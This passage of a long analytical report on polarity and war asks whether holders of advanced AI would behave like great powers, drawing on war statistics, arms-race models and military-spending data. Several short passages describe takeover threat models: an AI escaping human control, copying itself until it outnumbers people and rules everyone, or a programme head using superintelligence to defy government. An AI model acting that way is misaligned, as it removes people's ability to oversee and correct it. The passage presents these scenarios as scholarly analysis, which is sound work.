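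Other researchers have found a decline by asking when the pattern of wars changed. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest. It found a change for the better, most likely in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

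The result also depends on the measure used. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, repeated Clauset's test with battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population. They found a decline after 1950 in this rate but not in the absolute number of deaths. Clauset objects that adjusting for population assumes wars grow in proportion to the world's population, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The adjusted figure is still the right one for estimating a person's risk of dying in battle, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the causes of war have changed.

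Spagat and colleagues later argued that the data hid part of the decline. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes a war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, despite many colonial conquests there. It also starts too late to include the Napoleonic Wars. Both omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Using the 252 conventional wars in Project Mars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars began much less often after 1950. This is the best evidence so far that conventional war has declined, but it includes great powers' wars of conquest against much weaker opponents, so it cannot show that great powers became less likely to fight one another.

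Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found several changes in battle deaths, including one before and one after the world wars. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, found breaks in 1913 and 1946, but they had set their method to favour dates near 1914 and 1939, so their result is weaker evidence of a break at the world wars than the same result would be from a method that favoured no dates.

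Even an exact date would not reveal the cause, because bipolarity, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the Korean War all came between 1945 and 1950. Spagat and colleagues think that leaders learned restraint from the Korean War. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country, and both attempts ended in disaster. Afterwards the superpowers mostly accepted each other's spheres of influence and learned to keep their wars limited. If that lesson kept the peace, the number of great powers and their weapons are not enough to explain it.

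## Which distribution of power carries the heaviest arms burden

The superpowers learned to keep their wars limited after Korea, but they went on arming against each other. An arms burden is the share of national income that a state spends on its armed forces, and states bear it even when they are at peace. If two states never fight but each spends a tenth of its income on deterrence for fifty years, each gives up the equivalent of five years' income.

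A country's arms burden can stay level while its military spending rises sharply. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China's military spending rose by 62 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but its burden was 1.7 per cent of output in both years because its economy grew about as fast.

### Arming in response to a rival

Richardson's model of an arms race sets a state's response to its rival's arms against the cost of its own. The full version also has a constant, *g*, for grievances or ambitions that would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour:

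yearly change in arms = *k* × rival's arms − *a* × own arms + *g*

As before, *k* is the strength of the response and *a* is the restraint from cost. When two identical states reach a steady level of arms, that level is *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*). With *g* at 1 and *a* at 0.5, they settle at 5 if *k* is 0.3 and at 10 if *k* is 0.4. A pair that responds slightly more strongly can therefore end up with twice the arms and no more security.

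Richardson found that the model closely fitted the spending of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913, but his data covered only four yearly increases. Castillo, Lowell and colleagues (2001) examined a longer period, 1870 to 1939, in *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, a RAND study of France, Germany, Russia, Japan and the United States. They found no consistent relation between a state's spending and the number of soldiers its rivals had. The best predictor of a state's spending was its own spending the year before.

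Richardson's model also has no war in it, so it cannot show how many arms are enough to prevent one.

### Fearon's war constraint

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A state can use its arms to deter an attack, take territory, or gain more say in disputes settled without fighting, such as those over trade or influence in third countries.

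1. Each state gains in these disputes by arming more than the other. If both do it, their efforts cancel out and the money is wasted.
2. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can agree, even tacitly, to hold their arms down, because each knows the other can start arming again.
3. They can go only so far. If arms fall too low, one state could do better by building up and attacking. This limit is the war constraint.
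4. Arms bought for deterrence use up income, which makes the status quo worth less to both states and war more tempting. Each then needs still more arms to deter the other.

Conclusion: two states can carry a heavy arms burden even if they stay at peace and know each other's aims.

The last point separates Fearon's model from the usual security dilemma, in which states that want only safety arm because they cannot be sure their neighbours want the same. In Fearon's model, better information about motives would not remove the cost.

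A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong the feedback in (4) can be. Each state earns 1 a year and spends *x* of it on arms. It also controls half of the disputed issues, worth 0.1 a year, so peace is worth 1.1 − *x* a year. The winner of a war keeps its income, no longer needs arms, controls all the issues (0.2) and gains territory worth 0.5, but bears lasting costs of 0.2. Victory is therefore worth 1.5 a year and defeat nothing.

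Suppose that an attacker puts a whole year's income into arms while its rival has only *x*, and that its chance of winning is *m* ÷ (*m* + *x*), where *m* is how much a unit of arms is worth in attack compared with defence. If both states care only about the long run, peace holds when

1.5 × *m* ÷ (*m* + *x*) ≤ 1.1 − *x*

The table gives the smallest burden that satisfies this condition. The third column gives the burden that would be enough if arms did not use up income.

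| Effectiveness of attack (*m*) | Burden needed for peace | Burden needed without the feedback | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 4% | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 7% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 11% | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 35% | 13% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | No level is enough | 15% | – |

When defenders have a large advantage, the feedback hardly matters. As attack becomes more effective, the feedback comes to account for most of the arms burden. At an effectiveness of 0.4, arms reduce the value of peace so quickly that no amount of them can deter an attack.

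The constraint also tightens when conquered territory is worth more or war costs less. With *m* at 0.2, raising the value of the territory from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the burden from 10 to about 16 per cent. Raising the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the burden to about 5 per cent. At 0.6 the states need no arms, because even certain victory would be worth no more than peace.

The war constraint sets only the lowest arms burden that cooperation can reach, so the Cold War could still be expensive even if nuclear weapons made that minimum low. The superpowers disagreed about Berlin, Korea, Cuba and much else, and each may have armed well beyond what deterrence required in order to get its way in these disputes.

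The model has only two states, so it cannot rank systems by their number of great powers. If others remain after a war, the winner still has to arm against them, so conquest is worth less. In the example with *m* at 0.2, if the winner must go on spending a tenth of its income on arms, the burden needed for peace falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. An attacker would also leave itself exposed to third parties, and allies could share the cost of defence. But two states could also combine against a third, which would then need enough arms to face both. The burden could therefore rise or fall as powers are added.

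### When a stronger attack leaves states better off

Fearon's model focused on how states keep the peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends it to cover what happens when they fail to keep it. In the extended model, states' welfare falls as the attacker's advantage grows, then partly recovers. Most scholars had assumed that a greater advantage for attackers always makes states worse off.

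While peace lasts, a larger advantage for the attacker is bad because states must spend more on deterrence. Once the advantage is too large for peace to hold, further increases make war cheaper. Wars end sooner and more decisively, leaving the winner with no rival to arm against. States also spend less on fighting them, because an extra unit of arms changes the odds most when neither attackers nor defenders are favoured, and matters less when striking first nearly settles the result.

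In the earlier example, with *m* at 0.35, peace costs 35 per cent of income and is worth 0.75 to each state. If attack becomes so strong that peace is impossible, but war is quick and its lasting cost falls to 0.1, victory is worth 1.6. An even chance of victory is then worth 0.8, slightly more than the expensive peace. But 0.8 is still far less than the 1.06 that peace is worth when defenders have a large advantage.

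That gain is an average across two states, one that ends up with 1.6 and one that no longer exists. The model assumes that states are indifferent to risk. If they disliked risk as much as the rulers in the earlier example of a divided territory, who valued a share *s* at √*s*, the war would be worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 0.4, and the expensive peace would be much better.

Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until new weapons and methods of organising armies allowed three successive leaders to unify the country around 1600. More than 250 years of peace followed. But Japan had hundreds of warring domains, and a ruler who defeated one still had to arm against the others. The savings on arms came only after one ruler had subdued them all. Napoleon won a series of quick victories, yet Europe's great powers were still arming against one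 another a century later.

The paper urges caution because governments have often overestimated how well attacking would work. Austria-Hungary expected to defeat Serbia quickly in 1914, and Iraq expected the same against Iran in 1980, but both wars lasted for years. States that can unite by agreement also get the savings without a war.

### What great powers have spent

Long-run figures for military spending are uncertain, particularly for the nineteenth century. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that missing values and measurement errors could undermine existing findings. Their dataset combines nine sources in a statistical model and gives a margin of error for each estimate. Our World in Data publishes these estimates as a share of economic output for 1816 to 2019.

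Before 1914 the great powers' peacetime burdens were mostly modest. Castillo and colleagues found that France, Germany and the United States did not greatly increase the share of output they devoted to their forces between 1870 and 1913, although all three were industrialising quickly. Japan's share more than doubled. Between the world wars, spending rose sharply in every country they studied except the United States, despite the Depression. A comparison by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, puts Germany's burden at about 4 per cent before 1914 and 17 per cent in 1938. These figures are rough, but the difference is far too large to be explained by rounding.

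The American average of nearly 10 per cent from 1950 to 1970 includes the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The Soviet burden is harder to establish because the government published misleading budgets and set its own prices. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 per cent of output to 11–13 per cent. It had concluded that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought, so a military of roughly the same size took up more of the country's resources.

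| Period | Usual classification | State | Arms burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | Multipolar | Germany | About 4% |
| 1938 | Multipolar | Germany | 17% |
| 1950–1970 | Bipolar | United States | Nearly 10% |
| Mid-1970s | Bipolar | Soviet Union | 11–13% |
| 2009 | Unipolar | United States | Nearly 5% |
| 2025 | Disputed | United States | 3.1% |
| 2025 | Disputed | China | 1.7% |
| 2025 | Disputed | Russia | 7.5% |

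World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest SIPRI has recorded, after eleven years of growth. That was 2.5 per cent of world output, the highest share since 2009, according to SIPRI. Russia's burden reflects its war in Ukraine, and Ukraine spent about 40 per cent of its own output on its forces.

The average burden on a great power also depends on which states count as great powers. In the latest figures, it is 4.1 per cent for the United States, China and Russia, but 2.4 per cent for the United States and China alone. Together, the three states spend about 2.8 per cent of their combined output on arms, which is less than their simple average because Russia's economy is small.

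### Whether the bipolar peace was the expensive one

In peacetime, the bipolar system put a heavier arms burden on its leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union spent at least twice as large a share of their output on arms as Germany did before 1914, and Germany was one of the more heavily armed states of its day. The American burden has also been much lower since the Cold War ended.

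The comparison changes if it includes the wars. If great powers spend 4 per cent of output in peacetime and 50 per cent during a general war, their average burden reaches 10 per cent when they are at war for 13 per cent of the time, or about six years in 45. The two world wars took up about ten of the 45 years from 1901 to 1945. On these assumptions, the multipolar system was more expensive overall, even without counting the deaths and the ruined cities. Someone who prefers many powers because they armed lightly before 1914 has to assume that a war like the First World War can be avoided.

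The number of great powers probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Germany's burden rose from about 4 to 17 per cent within systems that most scholars call multipolar. America's fell from roughly 14 per cent in 1953 to about 5 per cent in the late 1970s, while the Soviet Union remained its only serious rival. Changes this large with the same number of powers show that something else has a strong effect.

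The threat each superpower faced is an obvious possible explanation for its arms burden. The two had opposing ideologies as well as opposing armies, and each feared a surprise attack that could destroy it within hours. Their regimes also differed, and the Soviet leadership could hold down consumption for decades without facing an election.

Income also changed, and the same share of output is a greater sacrifice for a poor country, which has to feed its people before it can buy weapons. Our World in Data describes a measure that adjusts for this by subtracting a subsistence allowance, usually $3 per person per day, from output before calculating the burden. A country with an output of $2,000 per head that spends 4 per cent on arms is using 8.8 per cent of what remains after subsistence. A country with $20,000 per head that spends 10 per cent is using 10.6 per cent, so most of the apparent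 difference disappears. The correction would matter more for Russia or Japan in 1900 than for Britain or Germany, which were already much richer.

### Why states arm

The evidence on individual countries supports the idea that threat matters more than growing wealth for military spending. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's yearly risk of a deadly military dispute from circumstances such as its neighbours' strength, its trade, and whether it and its neighbours were democracies. An increase of one percentage point in this risk predicted about 3 per cent more spending.

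This makes it possible to estimate how much polarity might affect military spending by changing the threat of war. In the earlier illustration, one power's yearly risk of war rose from 1 to 4 per cent if the system went from two great powers to five and the risk for each pair stayed the same. At the rate Nordhaus and colleagues found, that increase would raise military spending by about 9 per cent, for example from 4 to 4.4 per cent of output. For spending to rise from 4 to 10 per cent of output, the yearly risk would have to increase by about 31 percentage points. Most of the countries in the study were small, and great powers may react more strongly, since they also arm to influence events far from home. Even so, it is hard to attribute the Cold War burden to a change in the number of rivals alone.

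Castillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about great powers using a different method. They divided the years from 1870 to 1939 into three periods and asked why each of five states increased its military spending in each period, which gave them 15 episodes. Fear of other states helped drive the increase in 12. Ambition was the main motive in the other three, which were France, Russia and the United States before 1890. Only the governments of Germany before 1914 and Japan between the wars seem to have armed partly to win support at home. Each label is open to dispute, and a government that wants to expand has good reason to say it is afraid. All the episodes also come from a period usually called multipolar, so they can't show whether fear is stronger when there are two great powers.

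A leading state's restraint can also make others spend more. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) studied sixteen countries from 1870 to 1913 and found that low military spending by Britain and the United States encouraged higher spending elsewhere. This fits hegemonic stability theory, in which other states save money when a leader pays for order. The same may have happened in 2025, when American spending fell by 7.5 per cent and the rest of the world's rose by 9.2 per cent. But the American fall came mainly from a lack of new military aid for Ukraine, and Russia's invasion gave European governments their own reason to arm.

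### How much safety the spending buys

If heavier spending made war much less likely, a high burden might be worth paying. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) tested this in *Military Spending and War* with data on 161 countries over 75 years. (João Monteiro, an economist, is not the Nuno Monteiro who wrote about unipolarity.) A 12 per cent increase in spending, about the size of a typical yearly change, went with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied, so the chance falls by only about half a percentage point. For a country with the average burden of 2.74 per cent of output, the extra spending is about a third of a per cent of output.

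The fall was concentrated in civil conflicts. Higher spending had no clear effect on a country's risk of conflict with other states. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, they again found no significant effect on direct conflict. They did find a significant effect when they included indirect conflicts, in which one country supports the other's enemies. An 11 per cent rise in the pair's joint spending went with a 5.3 per cent lower risk ten years later. But that analysis included only 61 conflicts, and few of the countries in either dataset were great powers.

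The results also give little support to the view that arms races cause wars, since conflict did not become more likely in the two or three years after a country increased its military spending. Over the long run the risk fell by 3.6 per cent in democracies and rose by 0.84 per cent in autocracies, perhaps because autocracies more often arm to attack. When conflicts occurred, higher spending made them deadlier. A 12 per cent increase in spending went with 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its own people.

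These estimates may understate deterrence. Governments build up their arms when they expect a conflict, which makes military spending look more dangerous than it is. The study also measures the effect of modest changes in spending, which in Fearon's model can be a poor guide to the effect of larger cuts. A state with more arms than the war constraint requires could save money at little risk, but a state with only the minimum could invite an attack by making even a small cut. A state cannot easily tell which position it is in, because the minimum depends on how its rival values a war.

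## Whether the holders of advanced AI would resemble great powers

The great powers whose wars and arms budgets scholars have studied all governed territory, taxed a population and commanded armed forces, and no higher authority could make them obey. OpenAI has no territory, citizens or army, and an American court can order it to stop what it is doing. The theories of war depend on the features that OpenAI lacks. In those theories, a state draws on its people and industry to pay for its forces, and it needs those forces because it exists under anarchy.

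### Governments, firms, alliances and AI systems

| Holder | Territory and population | Armed force of its own | No superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of a strong state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm | No | No | No, its home state can regulate it or take it over |
| Alliance | Only its members' | Only what its members lend it | Yes, but members can leave |
| AI system acting for itself | No | Only if it gains control of weapons | Only if it escapes human control |

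Of the likely holders of advanced AI, governments most resemble great powers, but a government does not become a great power just by acquiring AI. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres, yet it could not defend itself against the United States or China. Most governments that pass every test would also pass without AI.

Firms can look like states because they spend so much, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend on other companies as well as on their government. *Leading AI companies*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Yet both firms rent the hardware they use and own very little of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

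Even a firm with an army can be subject to a government. In the early nineteenth century the English East India Company ruled much of India and had roughly 200,000 soldiers. Parliament still regulated it, and in 1858, after a rebellion in India, transferred its powers to the Crown.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows that a firm can resist its government up to a point. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, although, as Segal notes, American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, the model kept processing targets after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. The government's reliance on the model gave Anthropic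 some leverage, but unlike a great power, the company could not defend itself by force.

Foreign governments may ignore the legal distinction between a firm and its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. The Chinese researchers saw the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will respond to a firm's breakthrough as if the firm's government had made it.

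A holder could also escape its government's control. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay, describes how the head of a government research programme could use a superintelligence to defy the president, Congress and the army. The head of a firm might do the same. The scenario requires an AI that can defeat an army before the government notices the danger and seizes the data centres. It also assumes that the government has no comparable AI.

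An alliance can use its members' territory and soldiers only while those members agree. In 1966, for example, France withdrew its forces from NATO's joint command and made allied troops leave the country. Several states that share an AI system but keep separate armies and foreign policies form a bloc rather than a new great power.

An AI system acting for itself would at first be less like a great power than like rebels hiding in another country. It would depend on people to power and repair the data centres it ran in, and they could switch it off if they found every copy. But its position could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people, and that one beyond human control might end up ruling everyone.

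### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes China's total hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025, but the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be about a third of China's computing power.

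China is closer to the United States in model quality. Since 2023, the most capable model at any given time has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and tries to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

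The two countries' AI industries are organised differently. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. China's AI industry therefore has no single point of failure, which makes it harder for a rival to cripple by sabotaging one developer. But having more developers does not increase the number of countries with advanced AI.

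Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Neither the United States nor China is self-sufficient in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the United States has 5,427 data centres, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips inside them. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. A crisis over Taiwan would threaten both countries' supply of chips. Waltz's case for two great powers begins with the claim that each can protect itself with its own resources, which fits the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals better than their AI industries.

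### Why the number of laboratories is the wrong count

During the Cold War the United States had two rival laboratories designing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and from 1955 the Soviet Union also had two. The world still had only two superpowers, because each government controlled the weapons its laboratories designed. Four imagined cases show how the same reasoning applies to AI.

| Case | Leading developers or holders | Polarity |
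|---|---|---|
| Five leading firms in one country | 5 | Unipolar in AI; other great powers may remain |
| Two rival states with five firms each | 10 | Bipolar |
| Near-frontier open-weight models in many hands | Hundreds | The same as before the models spread |
| One state with a decisive strategic advantage | One or more | Unipolar, until the state uses its advantage to rule the rest |

In the first case, the five firms may compete fiercely, but they can sue one another, and their government can regulate or nationalise them all. Other states may remain great powers without frontier AI if they can still deter an attack, in which case the world would be unipolar in AI but multipolar in the ordinary sense.

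In the second case, the ten firms form 45 pairs. In 20 of them, both firms are in the same country and obey the same government. The other 25 pairs each have one firm in each of the two countries, so only one pair of states could go to war. Treating each firm as a great power would greatly overstate the number of possible wars.

The third case is partly real, because anyone can download an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best of these models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, though by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and would need at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of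 memory each. A university or a criminal gang could rent that many, but a state with a million chips could run tens of thousands of copies. Some small holders might use such a model to attack a power grid or develop a weapon. That could make the world much more dangerous without adding a great power, unless the model also let its holder withstand an attack by a state.

In the fourth case, one state can get its way in everything that matters and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Russia has about 1,700 nuclear warheads deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. If a surprise attack and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of them, about 17 would still get through, and if they stopped 99.9 per cent, about two would.

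If a state gained such an advantage and used it to rule the others, it would end anarchy, and counting great powers would no longer be a useful way to describe the world.

### A leading state is not a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if everybody followed it and enforced it on everybody else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

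In a multipolar scenario, by contrast, no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that forecasting such a world also requires information about how the agents interact. But the part of the book it summarises is about economics, not war. If machines can cheaply replace workers, wages may fall below what a person needs to live on, while the owners of capital receive nearly all income. If new digital minds also receive resources from a common pool, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short. These scenarios therefore leave open much of what a historian of great powers would want to know.

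The word "unipolar" causes confusion because some writers on AI use it for what Bostrom calls a singleton. *The Polarity Problem* uses it for a future shaped by a single superintelligence, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* uses it for a future that one nation controls through a decisive strategic advantage. In international relations scholarship, the other states in a unipolar system remain independent.

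The United States after 1991 had neither of a singleton's powers. It could not remove the nuclear threat from Russia, which still had thousands of warheads even as its economy collapsed. The United States helped pay to dismantle some Russian missiles, but only with Moscow's consent. Nor could it tax other countries or settle their borders, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 despite American objections.

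The American lead could also be lost. Layne and Waltz predicted that new great powers would soon end it. Monteiro thought nuclear weapons could help it last, because they let other major powers feel safe without matching American strength. But Bostrom thought a singleton might be permanent if surveillance and other technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew.

Evidence about unipolarity is therefore of little use for understanding permanent control of the world. Wohlforth explained why other major powers would choose not to challenge the United States, and Monteiro explained why some weaker states would resist it. Under a singleton, no state could hope to succeed at challenging or resisting it. The evidence may be more useful for the years before a singleton forms, when other states can still fight to prevent it.

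### Peace and violence under a single authority

A closer comparison is the inside of a state or an empire, where one authority claims the right to settle every dispute. California and Nevada have argued over water for generations, but neither keeps an army to fight the other. Bostrom argues similarly that a well-governed singleton could end arms races, which are wasteful even when no war follows. It could also keep states from racing to develop technologies that might destroy them all.

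But a single authority can break down or turn on its own people. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, killed about 20 million people by a common estimate, many of them through famine and disease. Between 1975 and 1979 Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government killed about 1.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, through executions, starvation and forced labour.

Bostrom lists foreign intervention among the things that limit the damage a bad government can do. Vietnam, for example, invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge. People can also emigrate, better-run states can overtake a failing one, and reformers can copy the better-run states. None of this would work against a bad singleton, a single power governing the whole world, because there would be no other states. An AI-based surveillance system good enough to prevent civil war could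 also make it impossible to overthrow a murderous ruler.

*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives a more hopeful account of a singleton that wants only wealth. In its model, a superintelligence with no rivals has an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, so it behaves like a rational autocrat and does not take everything. Suppose people produce 100 units a year if the ruler takes 30, but stop producing if it takes all 100. After four years, a ruler that takes 30 a year has 120 units, while one that took everything in the first year still has 100. But this restraint depends on the ruler needing people's work. If machines can do the work more cheaply, as in Bostrom's multipolar economy, the ruler loses little by taking everything.

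The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued in the book *Bounding Power* that people need protection from both anarchy, which can leave states free to attack one another, and hierarchy, which can leave the ruler unrestrained. A review by Inoguchi (2008), also titled *Bounding Power*, places the book within a revival of classical political theory. Deudney's remedy comes from the republican tradition, which divides power among bodies that can check one another. A favourite example is the early United States, whose member states gave up much of their independence without creating an all-powerful central government. That union kept the peace among its members for more than seventy years, then broke down in a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

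Deudney's worry applies even to a singleton with good aims, because aims and rulers change. In 2024 Deudney and Devanshu Singh extended the republican argument to the control of superintelligence. Dividing power over such a system would help only if no single body could use it without the others' consent. If the engineers who run it can give it orders on their own, a legislature meant to check them has no means of enforcing its decisions.

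### Whether AI would change the ranking of states

All these dangers depend on AI being able to give its holder great power over others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks), would not automatically bring dominance. The state that built it would first have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and the AI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

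CNAS considers five ways in which AGI could change American or Chinese power: faster economic growth, more influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a loss of control over the AI, and political effects. A country could gain from some of these and lose from others. For example, its factories might produce more while job losses divided its people and weakened support for commitments abroad. The first country to build AGI could therefore end up weaker if it handled the consequences badly.

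The lead may also be too short to exploit. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to pull far ahead, since Chinese developers usually follow American ones within months and at a fraction of the cost. A few months might still matter if AI began to improve itself very quickly, which the article describes as unlikely.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that industrial revolutions favoured the states that spread new general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing across more industries. In the 1980s Japan did very well in consumer electronics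 and memory chips, but the United States made wider use of computers. *National Power After AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly compares a widely adopted technology to a change in the environment, which helps some states and harms others depending on their resources and institutions.

On this view, it matters that Chinese firms emphasize practical uses of AI more than American firms do, as Gul reports. But that emphasis does not guarantee success, and a country with far fewer chips has less computing power to spread.

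A state can also remain a great power without leading in technology. Joshua Shifrinson points out in a Cato Institute article that Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914 but still central to European multipolarity. The Soviet Union never came close to matching American technology overall. Russia could remain a great power with second-rate AI as long as its nuclear forces could survive an attack.

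Ding's historical cases involved machines that people took decades to learn to use. Factories had to replace their equipment, and universities had to train engineers. If advanced AI could do much of that work itself, it might spread through an economy far faster. The country that had it first would then benefit sooner, and its rivals would have less time to catch up. That country would still have to build power stations and factories.

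## Whether the causes of war among states would operate among AI holders

The United States and China are great powers by most definitions, but advanced AI could still change why they might fight. It could strengthen some old causes of war, weaken others, and add one that no state has faced before.

### Misjudging a rival's strength

States have often gone to war because one misjudged the other's strength, as Russia misjudged Japan's in 1904. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make strength harder to judge. Intelligence agencies can count aircraft and missiles, but counting the chips in a data centre gives only a rough idea of what the AI running on them can do, and developers' tests of AI are imprecise. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its networks, so both sides might expect to win.

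AI could also reduce misjudgement. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help governments monitor arms agreements, and that it might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions. But an AI that searches satellite photographs for missile silos makes an older kind of military strength easier to see, and may reveal little about a rival's newest AI model.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes opposing views on whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. In her view, a fast and open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.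 Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but racing states have a strong reason to hide their progress.

AI holders may not be able to keep their technology secret for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord expects the key ideas behind advanced AI to leak at a similar rate, even from a project guarded as closely.

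Uncertainty can also make governments cautious. Fearon, another contributor to the collection, points out that a general who suspects an enemy has penetrated the army's computers will trust complicated plans less. Fearon thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides have it.

Two AI holders have only each other to assess, but if there are five, a state planning to attack one rival has to guess whether each of the other three will help it, help its target or stay out, which makes 27 possible line-ups. Waltz would expect this uncertainty to lead to more mistakes, while Deutsch and Singer would expect it to lead to more caution. AI makes each guess harder but does not settle their disagreement.

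### Attacking a rival's AI project

Economic growth seldom shifts power fast enough to provoke a preventive war. AI that rapidly improved itself might, and a government could fear such a shift long before anyone knew whether it was possible.

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

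In the RAND analysis, the likelihood of an attack depends on the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to develop it will keep its lead. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, inferred that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack.

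*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which human participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first holder an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. However, they were giving advice in an exercise and did not have to live with a war.

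Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would turn the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, has three steps.

1. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence will fear for its survival.
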